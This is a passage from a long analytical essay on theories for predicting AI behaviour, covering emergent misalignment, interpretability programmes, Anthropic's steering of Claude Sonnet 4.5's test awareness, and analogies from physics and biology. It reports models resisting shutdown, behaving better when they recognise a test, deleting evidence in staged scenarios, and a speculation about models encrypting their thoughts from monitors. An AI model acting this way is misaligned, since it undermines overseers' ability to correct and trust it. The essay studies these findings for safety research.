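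RobertM also objects to the definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would count as almost totally incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The arithmetic for the software tests supports his objection. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from passing half the time to nine times in ten therefore becomes more incoherent on this measure, although most people would call it more dependable. In reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

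The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but it has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument can support fewer of the possible answers to a question than a long one can. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

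The method also requires a known right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They believe the training objectives behind their other tasks were close to what people wanted, and they worry that bias would become the main source of error where developers had rewarded the wrong thing. So the experiments don't show how often a model trained towards a bad goal will pursue it consistently. All the models they name date from 2025, and the pattern may differ in newer ones.

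Even with these limits, the results weaken the rational-agent account as a tool for predicting failures. If errors on long tasks mostly vary from one attempt to the next, knowing a model's goal helps predict what it will do when it succeeds, but is much less help in predicting what will go wrong. The hospital could reduce such errors by repeating the task. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. Running each discharge summary five times and comparing the results would catch an allergy that the model omits now and then, but would miss one that it omits every time. Repetition would also be of little use once a model acts in the world, where nobody can undo the first attempt. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single number for incoherence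 obscures the differences between at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and fixes.

### Predicting errors from the training task

One can also predict a system's behaviour from a general account of it without assuming that it has goals. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, starts from the problem that a language model is trained to solve, which consists of the training task, the distribution of the training data, and the architecture. Since the basic task is next-word prediction, a language model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood ought to make no difference.

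The rot-13 cipher, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on so that "cat" becomes "png", provides a clean test. Decoding it takes the same steps whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or bizarre, so a program written for the purpose would do equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues found that the language models of 2023 decoded likely sentences more reliably than unlikely ones. They had predicted this pattern from the training task before testing for it, and equal accuracy on both kinds of sentence would have contradicted the prediction.

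The scores are now out of date. Developers have since added long rounds of training that rewards models for correct answers, often after extended reasoning. A model that reasons first can write out a cipher one letter at a time, and each step is an easy piece of text even if the finished sentence is strange. The account can accommodate this change because the training task is one of its three components. But it then needs new predictions, which are harder to derive because "earn a reward on these problems" implies less about particular errors than "predict the next word" does.

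How much of the old pattern survives depends on how much later training changes the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite conflicting evidence in *The Persona Selection Model*. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in their original training data, as the account would predict. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained further on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn abilities from scratch.

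In the hospital case, the theory implies that the danger lies with unusual patients. A model trained on thousands of notes in which a drug comes in a standard dose may write that dose for a patient whose dose is different. This warning is useful and doesn't require examining the inside of the network, but it doesn't include an error rate.

### Character learned from human writing

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a theory based on character. In pre-training, a language model learns to continue human documents of every kind. To continue a story or a forum argument well, it has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers train the model on conversations in which an "Assistant" answers a user. On this theory, post-training mostly selects and refines one persona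 that the model can already simulate, and that persona's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

According to the theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. The reasoning resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts probability towards hypotheses under which that evidence was likely. For example, if a model starts out treating the Assistant as almost certainly careful, training it on answers that contain security flaws nobody asked for should make it treat a careful Assistant as less likely.

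| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing flawed code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 22% | 1% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | 39% | 20% |
| Malicious | 2% | 80% | 39% | 80% |

Each new figure is the old probability multiplied by the chance in the third column, then rescaled so that the new figures add up to 100 per cent. A malicious character also lies and threatens people, so the training should change the model's behaviour in conversations unrelated to code. Each example changes a network far less in real training, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not fully support a strict reading of training as Bayesian updating.

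Researchers have observed roughly this kind of change, which they call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then wrote that it wanted to harm humans or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. Training a model on wrong answers to medical questions can also lead to harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations, which is relevant to hospitals that plan to train a model further on their own records.

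These results surprised researchers. The idea that language models simulate characters goes back at least to 2022, but Marks and colleagues applied it to emergent misalignment after the experiments, so it is an explanation of the results, not a prediction. Anyone proposing a theory in 2026 would make sure it fit the well-known findings of 2025.

A variation on the experiment, called inoculation prompting, is a stronger test of the persona theory. If the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same flawed answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. On the persona theory, this is because a character who supplies insecure code on request is only following instructions. All three characters in the table would then be about equally likely to write the code, so the starting probabilities would barely change. This too is an explanation of a known result, but at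 least one simple rival fails to explain it. A theory on which bad outputs simply make a bad model would predict the same damage whether or not the user asked for insecure code.

Research on the internal activity of networks also supports this view. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that represents some property of the text, that was more active in versions with emergent misalignment. Turning the feature up increased the misaligned behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, which suggests that the extra training strengthened a feature the model already had. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence could make their own theory look better supported than it is, because features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than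 new ones.

### What the persona theory can't absorb

Some of language models' behaviour is nothing like a person's. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect before correcting themselves in the next line. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly. If a character in a novel gives the wrong boiling point for water, the author may have intended the error or may not have known the right figure. Neither possibility counts against the idea that the author is portraying a character.

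This reply is reasonable, but the theory rules out much less if human-like behaviour counts as support and any other behaviour is put down to the model's inability to play its part. The theory needs an independent way to check whether the model lacked the ability. One test is whether the model can do the same task when it continues an ordinary document. If it counts letters correctly there and miscounts them only as the Assistant, lack of ability can't explain the error.

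It is also unclear how much of a model's behaviour the persona is supposed to explain. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the underlying network has no aims of its own and only runs the simulation. At the other, it has alien aims and plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message at the point where it gives the result of a coin toss. Heads would give the model a task it likes, and tails one it dislikes. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations of the experiment, the model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about half. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The persona's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences itself.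 Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this one settle the matter.

They name conditions under which the theory might fail. Much longer post-training could teach a model aims that belong to no persona, and so could tasks that no human character has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. They haven't found the theory a weaker guide since post-training increased greatly in 2025, but they present this as an intuition, not a measurement.

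The theory also makes testable predictions. For example, training a model to keep its instructions secret by claiming not to know them should make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't share them should not. Tice and colleagues (2026) reported something similar for pre-training, where adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

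If the persona theory is right, the hospital can use some of its evidence from coding to predict how the model will handle patient notes. A model that admitted uncertainty and asked before deleting files probably has a cautious persona, and the same persona will write the summaries. None of the general theories so far would let the hospital infer anything more useful, but this inference covers only the model's intentions. Marks and colleagues expect a model's abilities to limit how well it carries out its intentions, so a conscientious model could still miss an allergy listed in a badly formatted table.

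Even the intentions may not carry over uniformly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment that follows narrow training as broad but uneven, with some test questions drawing much worse answers than others. A single change of character doesn't by itself explain why one question draws a malicious answer and another doesn't. They found that a model's internal activity as it read a question before the narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is closer to a forecast than most of the evidence on emergent misalignment, but it depends on measuring a particular model on particular questions. A hospital that rents its model couldn't take those measurements, although the vendor could.

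## The view that domain-specific theories are enough

People who favour domain-specific theories expect most useful knowledge of AI systems to resemble the forecast Zhang and colleagues made, which works for one model on one set of questions, rather than a general law of AI behaviour. They accept that the same kind of equations govern every network, but they think local theories can meet people's needs whether or not anyone finds a broader one. The oldest arguments for this view come from people thinking about physics, ecology and insects.

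### Cartwright, Levins and Mitchell

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *The Dappled World* (1999) that even the laws of physics are local. She borrowed an example from Otto Neurath, a banknote blowing about a city square. Physicists can use mechanics to predict where a heavy ball will land in a vacuum, but they can't predict where the banknote will land. Cartwright argues that our evidence for the laws comes mostly from arrangements that keep other influences out, such as laboratory apparatus or the solar system. In her view, the laws' success there isn't evidence that they will succeed elsewhere, where we usually can't model all the influences at work. She concludes that we have reason to believe in a patchwork of laws, each holding where conditions suit it, but no reason to believe that any of them holds everywhere.

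Cartwright's critics reply that being unable to calculate the banknote's path doesn't show that the law of gravity has failed. Gravity still pulls on the banknote, and the best explanation of why one law works in so many separate arrangements is that it works everywhere. This reply is strong for gravity but weaker for AI. The counterpart of gravity in a network is the function f(x; θ), and nobody doubts that it operates on a discharge letter exactly as it does on code. The doubts are about higher-level regularities, such as "this model asks before doing anything risky", which researchers have seen mostly under test conditions. Someone could therefore reject Cartwright's view of physics and still accept it for the behaviour of AI systems.

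In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins explained why scientists can't build one model that does everything. A complete model of an ecosystem would have more parameters than anyone could measure, equations that no computer of the time could solve, and solutions too complicated for people to interpret. Ecologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that no simplified model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He concluded that they should use several models that give up different qualities, and put the most trust in results on which those models agree.

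Theories of AI divide in much the same way. A scaling law gives up realism, the persona theory gives up precision, and an account of how one model reads dosage tables gives up generality.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied to Levins in 1993 that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Adding a factor to a model can make it both more realistic and more general if the old model is the special case where that factor is zero. Neural networks also weaken Levins's premises, because researchers can read every parameter and a computer solves the equations whenever the model runs. His last difficulty remains, because a trillion numbers that reproduce a behaviour exactly don't help a person understand it.

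Sandra Mitchell's *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003) argues for combining partial models. Biologists have several models of how ants and bees divide work, including some based on genetic differences between workers and some based on learning. Mitchell says each model describes what one cause would do if it acted alone, while in any real colony several causes act together, in a mixture that varies. She concludes that the models aren't rivals, and that biologists should explain each colony by combining the models that apply to it, without expecting one theory to cover how they combine in every colony.

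One objection to combining theories is that a combination chosen after the outcome is known predicts nothing. Suppose a model is writing about a patient who takes an unusually high dose of a drug. The account in *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that the model may write the standard dose instead, while the persona theory suggests that a careful model will notice the odd figure and flag it. Both causes may be real, but unless somebody knows which is stronger in this model, the two theories together fit either outcome. Mitchell's approach works only if people can measure how the causes combine in a given case, which requires experiments on that case.

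### Google DeepMind's change of direction

None of these arguments shows that a general theory of AI must fail. More direct evidence comes from researchers who tried to understand networks almost completely. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, and for years its most ambitious practitioners hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal.

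The team gives two kinds of reason. One is that models now do much more that is worth studying, such as exploiting flaws in their training tasks or recognising when someone is testing them. The other is disappointment at how hard it is to trace a network's full computation. Networks store many features in overlapping patterns, so no single unit has a clear meaning. When a researcher disables one component to see what it does, others partly take over, so the experiment understates the component's importance. Modern systems also use long chains of reasoning, random sampling and outside tools, which make the full computation harder to trace.

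The team's experience with sparse autoencoders seems to have mattered most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will each have a meaning they can name. The team spent much of 2024 on the technique, and for months judged its progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The error fell but never came close to zero, and nobody could say how much a lower error mattered. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more by trying to use the features. They were good for discovering things researchers hadn't thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

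From this the team drew its central rule of judging research by proxy tasks. A proxy task is something researchers can attempt today, with a clear result, where success would be good evidence of progress on a problem they can't yet study. The task can simply be to test a prediction. For example, if one direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. This narrow claim has a good deal of empirical content, because a model that kept refusing would contradict it.

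Another of the team's examples shows how far such a theory applies. Researchers had found that some models, while working through a list of maths problems, disabled a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the written reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same instruction. The explanation that was right for Gemini was incomplete for these models, and nobody could have known this from the Gemini experiment alone.

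The team's claims are fairly modest. It sees full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and thinks the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good elsewhere, but it doesn't say that the goal is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it. It guesses that each network has some clear internal structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which nobody has made much progress.

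The programme still aims for some generality. Most of what researchers find inside today's models will soon be out of date, so the team expects its lasting product to be methods. It assumes that a method that works on a current model has a good chance of working on later, more dangerous ones. That is a claim about how results carry over from one system to another, and the team has little more than judgement to support it. The team prefers to study the most advanced models because it thinks findings about toy networks are too likely to be quirks of those networks.

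### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the alignment tests

The team's main example of partial understanding being enough comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic put the model through staged scenarios that gave it a chance to do wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model works for a company that has improperly shared confidential techniques, and it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's testing, Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of 100 such scenarios. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent.

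But in over 80 per cent of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well because it had noticed the test, the perfect score would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this awareness. Counting only the responses that don't mention a test wouldn't solve the problem, because the model might recognise one without saying so.

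Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself. They gave the model pairs of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded its internal activity h at the end of each, and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction, v, that roughly separates fictional from real. They then ran the tests again, and at every token pushed the model's activity the opposite way:

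$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

The researchers chose the strength α by trial and discarded garbled responses, because too low a value has no effect and too high a value turns the output into nonsense. They tested four directions made from pairs of texts and ten sparse-autoencoder features that seemed related to fiction, fakery or tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned, unaltered model | Misaligned, after the most effective push | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
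|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 scenarios) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

In the staged temptations, pushing the model along any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, but only some directions made it misbehave, mostly in 1 to 5 per cent of scenarios. The researchers also pushed equally hard along ten random features and saw no misaligned actions, so the force of the push alone probably didn't cause the misbehaviour. In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test, while the altered model deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test.

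*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* overstates Anthropic's results. It says that the tests measured awareness of evaluation instead of alignment, and that the intervention revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. That was the highest rate any direction produced, and it occurred on only one of three tests. On the sabotage scenarios, the altered model still did far better than Sonnet 4, and on financial crimes the intervention had no effect. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models.

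The DeepMind team also describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test, but Anthropic found no sign that the model wanted to fool anyone. Anthropic's researchers suspect that recognising a test just reminds the model of its ethical principles. The DeepMind team also concludes that a direction from one pair of texts beat the sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic's researchers don't rank them that way. They single out two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer, more varied audits, and one of these was a sparse-autoencoder feature.

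The directions may also contain more than awareness of tests. If a direction mixed "this is fictional" with "behave ethically", removing it would make the model behave worse simply because the ethical part was gone. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because neither the pairs of texts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. In 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of the model, the strength of four of these features predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

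Even so, the example supports the pragmatic view on its main point. Nobody knew which parts of the network recognised a test or how recognition led to better behaviour, and Anthropic says it still doesn't understand the mechanism. To show that the perfect score depended partly on a condition that may not hold in ordinary use, the researchers only needed to know that a certain direction was related to tests and that pushing against it changed the model's behaviour.

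The test put an altered model in an artificial scenario, so neither 0 nor 8 per cent is an estimate of the rate for an ordinary model in real use. Anthropic itself says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests probably wouldn't justify confidence about how it behaves in the real world. The problem remains in newer models. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity can largely be used to tell tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

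### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives only a little information, so the programmer may build up a mistaken picture. A proper debugger displays the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, full understanding of a network would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be behaving well either because it is good or because it suspects a test.

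Gao also argues that if the most powerful future systems differ greatly from today's, a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has the same problem, because they have no idea when it will break again. Someone who knew why the method worked would also know which changes threatened it. This is probably the best argument against relying on domain-specific theories, because a theory can be adequate inside its domain without showing where that domain ends, as the DeepMind team found with its explanation of shutdown.

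He also disputes that the field has stalled. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model fills in a name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found had over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to have few connections, whereas the earlier researchers had to work with an existing model. He thinks the techniques could probably extend to existing models, and his next target is an understandable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

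That is a long way from the systems people use now. One commenter on Gao's post argues that the goal is unattainable however well the research goes, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all in mind. The commenter adds that answering one question at a time doesn't help, because guaranteeing an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. If Gao would accept good evidence without a guarantee, the commenter doesn't see how his programme differs from the pragmatic one.

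A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether there could be a good mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole. A network like this would itself be a patchwork in Cartwright's sense. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know whether networks are like this. If they are, Gao's debugger would show a great many small programs, and a hospital would need to know which of them run on its notes.

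### Whether scores displace understanding

Research that looks inside networks is slow and expensive. Critics of the pragmatic programme also worry that if this research has to beat cheaper methods on a chosen task to survive, the surviving projects will be those that raised a score, whether or not anyone learned how the network works. In the comments on the DeepMind team's essay, one researcher argues that nobody can foresee the use of the most important discoveries, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the benefits of their theories before thinking of them.

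The team replies that a proxy task can itself be about understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it, which seems to test exactly what interpretability is for. But the team admits in a footnote that the participants had access to data that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the winning approaches amounted to an elaborate text search that revealed little about the network. The worry is therefore justified, but it also applies to Gao's measures of circuits, and he expects researchers to keep finding flaws in those.

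The philosophers Kästner and Crook make a related objection in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that studying a network piece by piece fails to show how the trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. They recommend the coordinated methods that biologists use to work out how an organism's parts function together. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly supports them, because Anthropic's researchers learned that one direction affected one kind of behaviour in some tests but couldn't explain why it had no effect in others.

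### Rejecting mechanisms without rejecting general laws

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise the ambitious programme much more harshly than the DeepMind team does. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that none has alone. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

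Their most interesting argument is about compression. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. A short explanation must therefore leave something out, and they expect it to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

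The argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, because most of the model's parameters may have little to do with that behaviour. For example, the rule for long multiplication fits on a page, and it fully explains how a system multiplies even if the same system also stores many facts about geography. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view to Hendrycks and Hiscott and hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Which side is right may well depend on the behaviour.

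Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla used for one task, but those components explained its behavior less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one collection of text and to quite another kind in a different collection.

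Hendrycks and Hiscott reject one level of description but still aim to generalise, though all this may sound like support for domain-specific theories. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where most stays constant and to "find generalizable rules" there. For AI, they favour representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once. This puts them closer to the persona theory, or even to learning mechanics with its averages, than to Cartwright. The tools they recommend are nevertheless very similar to those Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5, so researchers can agree about which experiment to run and still disagree about how far its result extends.

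### A passed test shows only that the test was passed

If every theory of a learned system is local, a theory's domain might be as small as a single case. Worden (2026) considers this limit in *AI and World Models* and argues that engineers never rely on tests alone. They use tests to confirm a theory of the device, then use the theory to predict what will happen in cases they haven't tried.

Worden's example is a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and gets 120 test problems right. If an ordinary calculator did this, we could conclude that it multiplies correctly, because we have a simple theory of how it works. But each entry in the table could be right or wrong independently of the others, so we can't infer anything about the remaining entries from the tests. Worden thinks neural networks are like the table. He says that when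 a network passes a test, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more", because the only full theory of the network is the list of its billions of parameters, which nobody can use except by running it.

This goes too far, even for the table. Suppose the 120 problems are a random sample of those that users will ask, and the program fails on a fraction p of all such problems. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)¹²⁰, which is below 5 per cent if p is more than about 0.025. As in an opinion poll, random sampling therefore lets the testers be fairly confident that the program fails on fewer than one problem in 40, without any theory of where the table came from.

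It takes many tests to be confident that failures are very rare. To show in the same way that a model misreads fewer than one note in 10,000, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 notes and find no errors. It would also have to assume that later notes come from the same population, and that the model doesn't behave differently when people are testing it. Sonnet 4.5 shows why the second assumption needs checking. So Worden is right that testing needs some theory to support it, but a modest theory about the inputs and the test conditions can be enough. He seems to accept something like this. He allows that a network might be worth using if it diagnoses patients better than doctors do in the same circumstances, and people could learn that only from its results.

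Worden's premise about theories is also too strong. A theory of a network doesn't have to list its parameters, just as a theory of a gas doesn't have to list every molecule's position. Scaling laws and the edge of stability both describe networks without mentioning any individual parameter. Worden could fairly answer that neither predicts whether a model will harm a patient.

### Irreducibility and hardness

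Some sceptics think they can settle the matter mathematically by appealing to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome can't be found faster than by going through all the steps. By contrast, astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between. If there is no such shortcut for a capable AI system acting in the world, the only way to learn what it will do in a situation is to put it there and watch.

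Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible in the relevant sense. Even if they are, the conclusion applies only to exact prediction. An ecologist who can't say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest may still be able to predict roughly what mixture of species the forest will contain. People who judge AI systems mostly want coarser answers like this, such as how often a model will miss an allergy. Irreducibility doesn't show whether other complex systems have yielded laws of this coarser kind, which has to be judged from their record.

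The argument also doesn't support the domain-specific view. A theory of how one model handles dosage tables is a shortcut too, since it predicts an output without running the model. If there are no shortcuts, local theories fail along with general ones, and only Worden's single cases remain. If there are shortcuts within a domain, the argument can't be used to establish in advance how wide a domain may be.

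Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give a more precise result in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They took many of the questions that researchers ask about circuits, such as which is the smallest set of components sufficient for a behaviour, and studied how the work of answering them grows with the size of the network. The simplest method is to try every set of components. A network with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. For many of these questions, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network, given standard assumptions in computer science. In many cases, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help.

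These are worst-case results, so they show that any given method will fail on some networks, but not that the networks people train are among them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that finding the best parameters is intractable in the worst case even for a network with three units, yet engineers now train networks with billions of parameters. They succeed because they accept good parameters instead of perfect ones, and because real data are easier to learn from than the worst case. Interpretability researchers might succeed for similar reasons, or by training networks that are easy to analyse, as Gao's group does. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions are tractable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated methods, with provable guarantees, for finding circuits.

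The hardness results don't apply to Anthropic's intervention on Sonnet 4.5, because it didn't require anyone to find a circuit. They are mainly a reason to doubt that we can get a complete and guaranteed explanation of every possible network, which Gao doesn't need.

They would matter more if something pushed networks towards the worst case. Suppose a developer uses an interpretability tool to detect bad intentions and then trains the model until the tool no longer detects any. The training may remove the intentions, but it also rewards any change that hides them from the tool. Another commenter on Gao's post suggests that a sufficiently capable system might encrypt its thoughts. Nobody would then have reason to expect the network to be one of the easy cases.

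## Whether other complex systems have yielded general laws

Nobody can calculate in advance how much a general theory of a complex system could predict, so the best evidence comes from past searches for such theories in other fields. Physicists found laws that hold across very different materials and rule out most of the ways those materials might otherwise behave. Biologists and network scientists reported patterns that seemed just as general, but they still disagree about whether those patterns exist.

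### Phase transitions

When someone heats water in a strong sealed container, the liquid expands and the vapour above it grows denser. At about 374 °C the two become identical, which physicists call the critical point. Just below it, the gap between the two densities follows a simple formula:

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$$

T is the temperature, T_c is the critical temperature, and β is about 0.33. Halving the distance to the critical temperature therefore leaves about 80 per cent of the gap. Older theories assume that each molecule is affected only by the average pull of the others. They imply a β of 0.5, which would leave 71 per cent, so an experiment can distinguish the two values.

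Carbon dioxide and xenon have the same β as water, although their molecules have little in common. So do certain magnets, whose magnetism fades with warming by the same formula. Physicists call this universality. It doesn't extend to the critical temperature, which depends on the details of the molecules and is about 17 °C for xenon.

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues explain in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) that water at its critical point contains droplets and bubbles of every size, from single molecules up to a limit called the correlation length. This length becomes very large close to the critical point, so the shape of one molecule barely affects the largest patterns.

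Physicists made this idea precise with a method called renormalisation. They group the molecules into small blocks, replace each block with its average, shrink the picture back to the original scale, and work out how the blocks affect each other. Each time they repeat this, most of the differences between xenon and water get smaller, until the two descriptions are practically the same. Differences in a few properties, such as the number of dimensions and how far the forces reach, never shrink, and materials that share these properties have the same β.

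Similarly, the average of a few hundred dice rolls follows a bell curve whatever numbers are on the faces, and the curve's position and width depend only on the mean and spread of a single roll. But this requires the rolls to be independent, and it fails if a very rare face has an enormous number.

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman discussed how to explain why different systems behave alike. Someone who simulated every molecule in a flask of xenon could explain why xenon has its critical exponent, but not why water has the same one. That would require showing that the differences between xenon and water don't affect the exponent. By this standard, finding the same regularity in many AI models is only part of a general theory. Researchers also need to show which differences between models are irrelevant, because otherwise they can't tell whether the regularity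 will hold in a new model.

Batterman also stressed that the mathematics assumes an infinite system, since only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. Jeremy Butterfield, another philosopher, replied that large finite systems come very close to that sharpness. The difference between finite and infinite hardly matters for a cup of water, which has about 10²⁵ molecules, but it matters a good deal for an animal's blood vessels or a network of a few thousand computers.

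The law covers many substances, but only near their critical points. Elsewhere, a substance's behavior depends on its molecular details. No universal exponent predicts that ice floats, for example, because that depends on the particular way water molecules bond.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber proposed that an animal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses per second at rest, grows as its body mass to the power 3/4. An animal ten times heavier than another should then use about 5.6 times as much energy (10^0.75). An older theory tied metabolic rate to heat loss through the skin, whose area grows as mass to the power 2/3, which gives a factor of 4.6.

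The gap between the two predictions widens with the difference in size. Biologists also use these laws to scale doses of medicine between species. The dose for a 70-kilogram person would be about 455 times the dose for a 20-gram mouse under the 3/4 law, and about 230 times under the 2/3 law.

Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published a derivation of the 3/4 law in 1997. They assumed that the smallest blood vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every mammal, so that metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, N. When a vessel branches, its branches together have the same cross-section as the original, which saves the heart energy. The total cross-section is therefore proportional to N at every level of branching. The vessels also get shorter at each branching, in the proportion that lets the network fill a three-dimensional body, which makes the longest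 vessels N^(1/3) times as long as a capillary. The volume of blood, V, is roughly cross-section times length, and it is proportional to body mass, M:

$$V \propto N \times N^{1/3} = N^{4/3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \propto V^{3/4} \propto M^{3/4}$$

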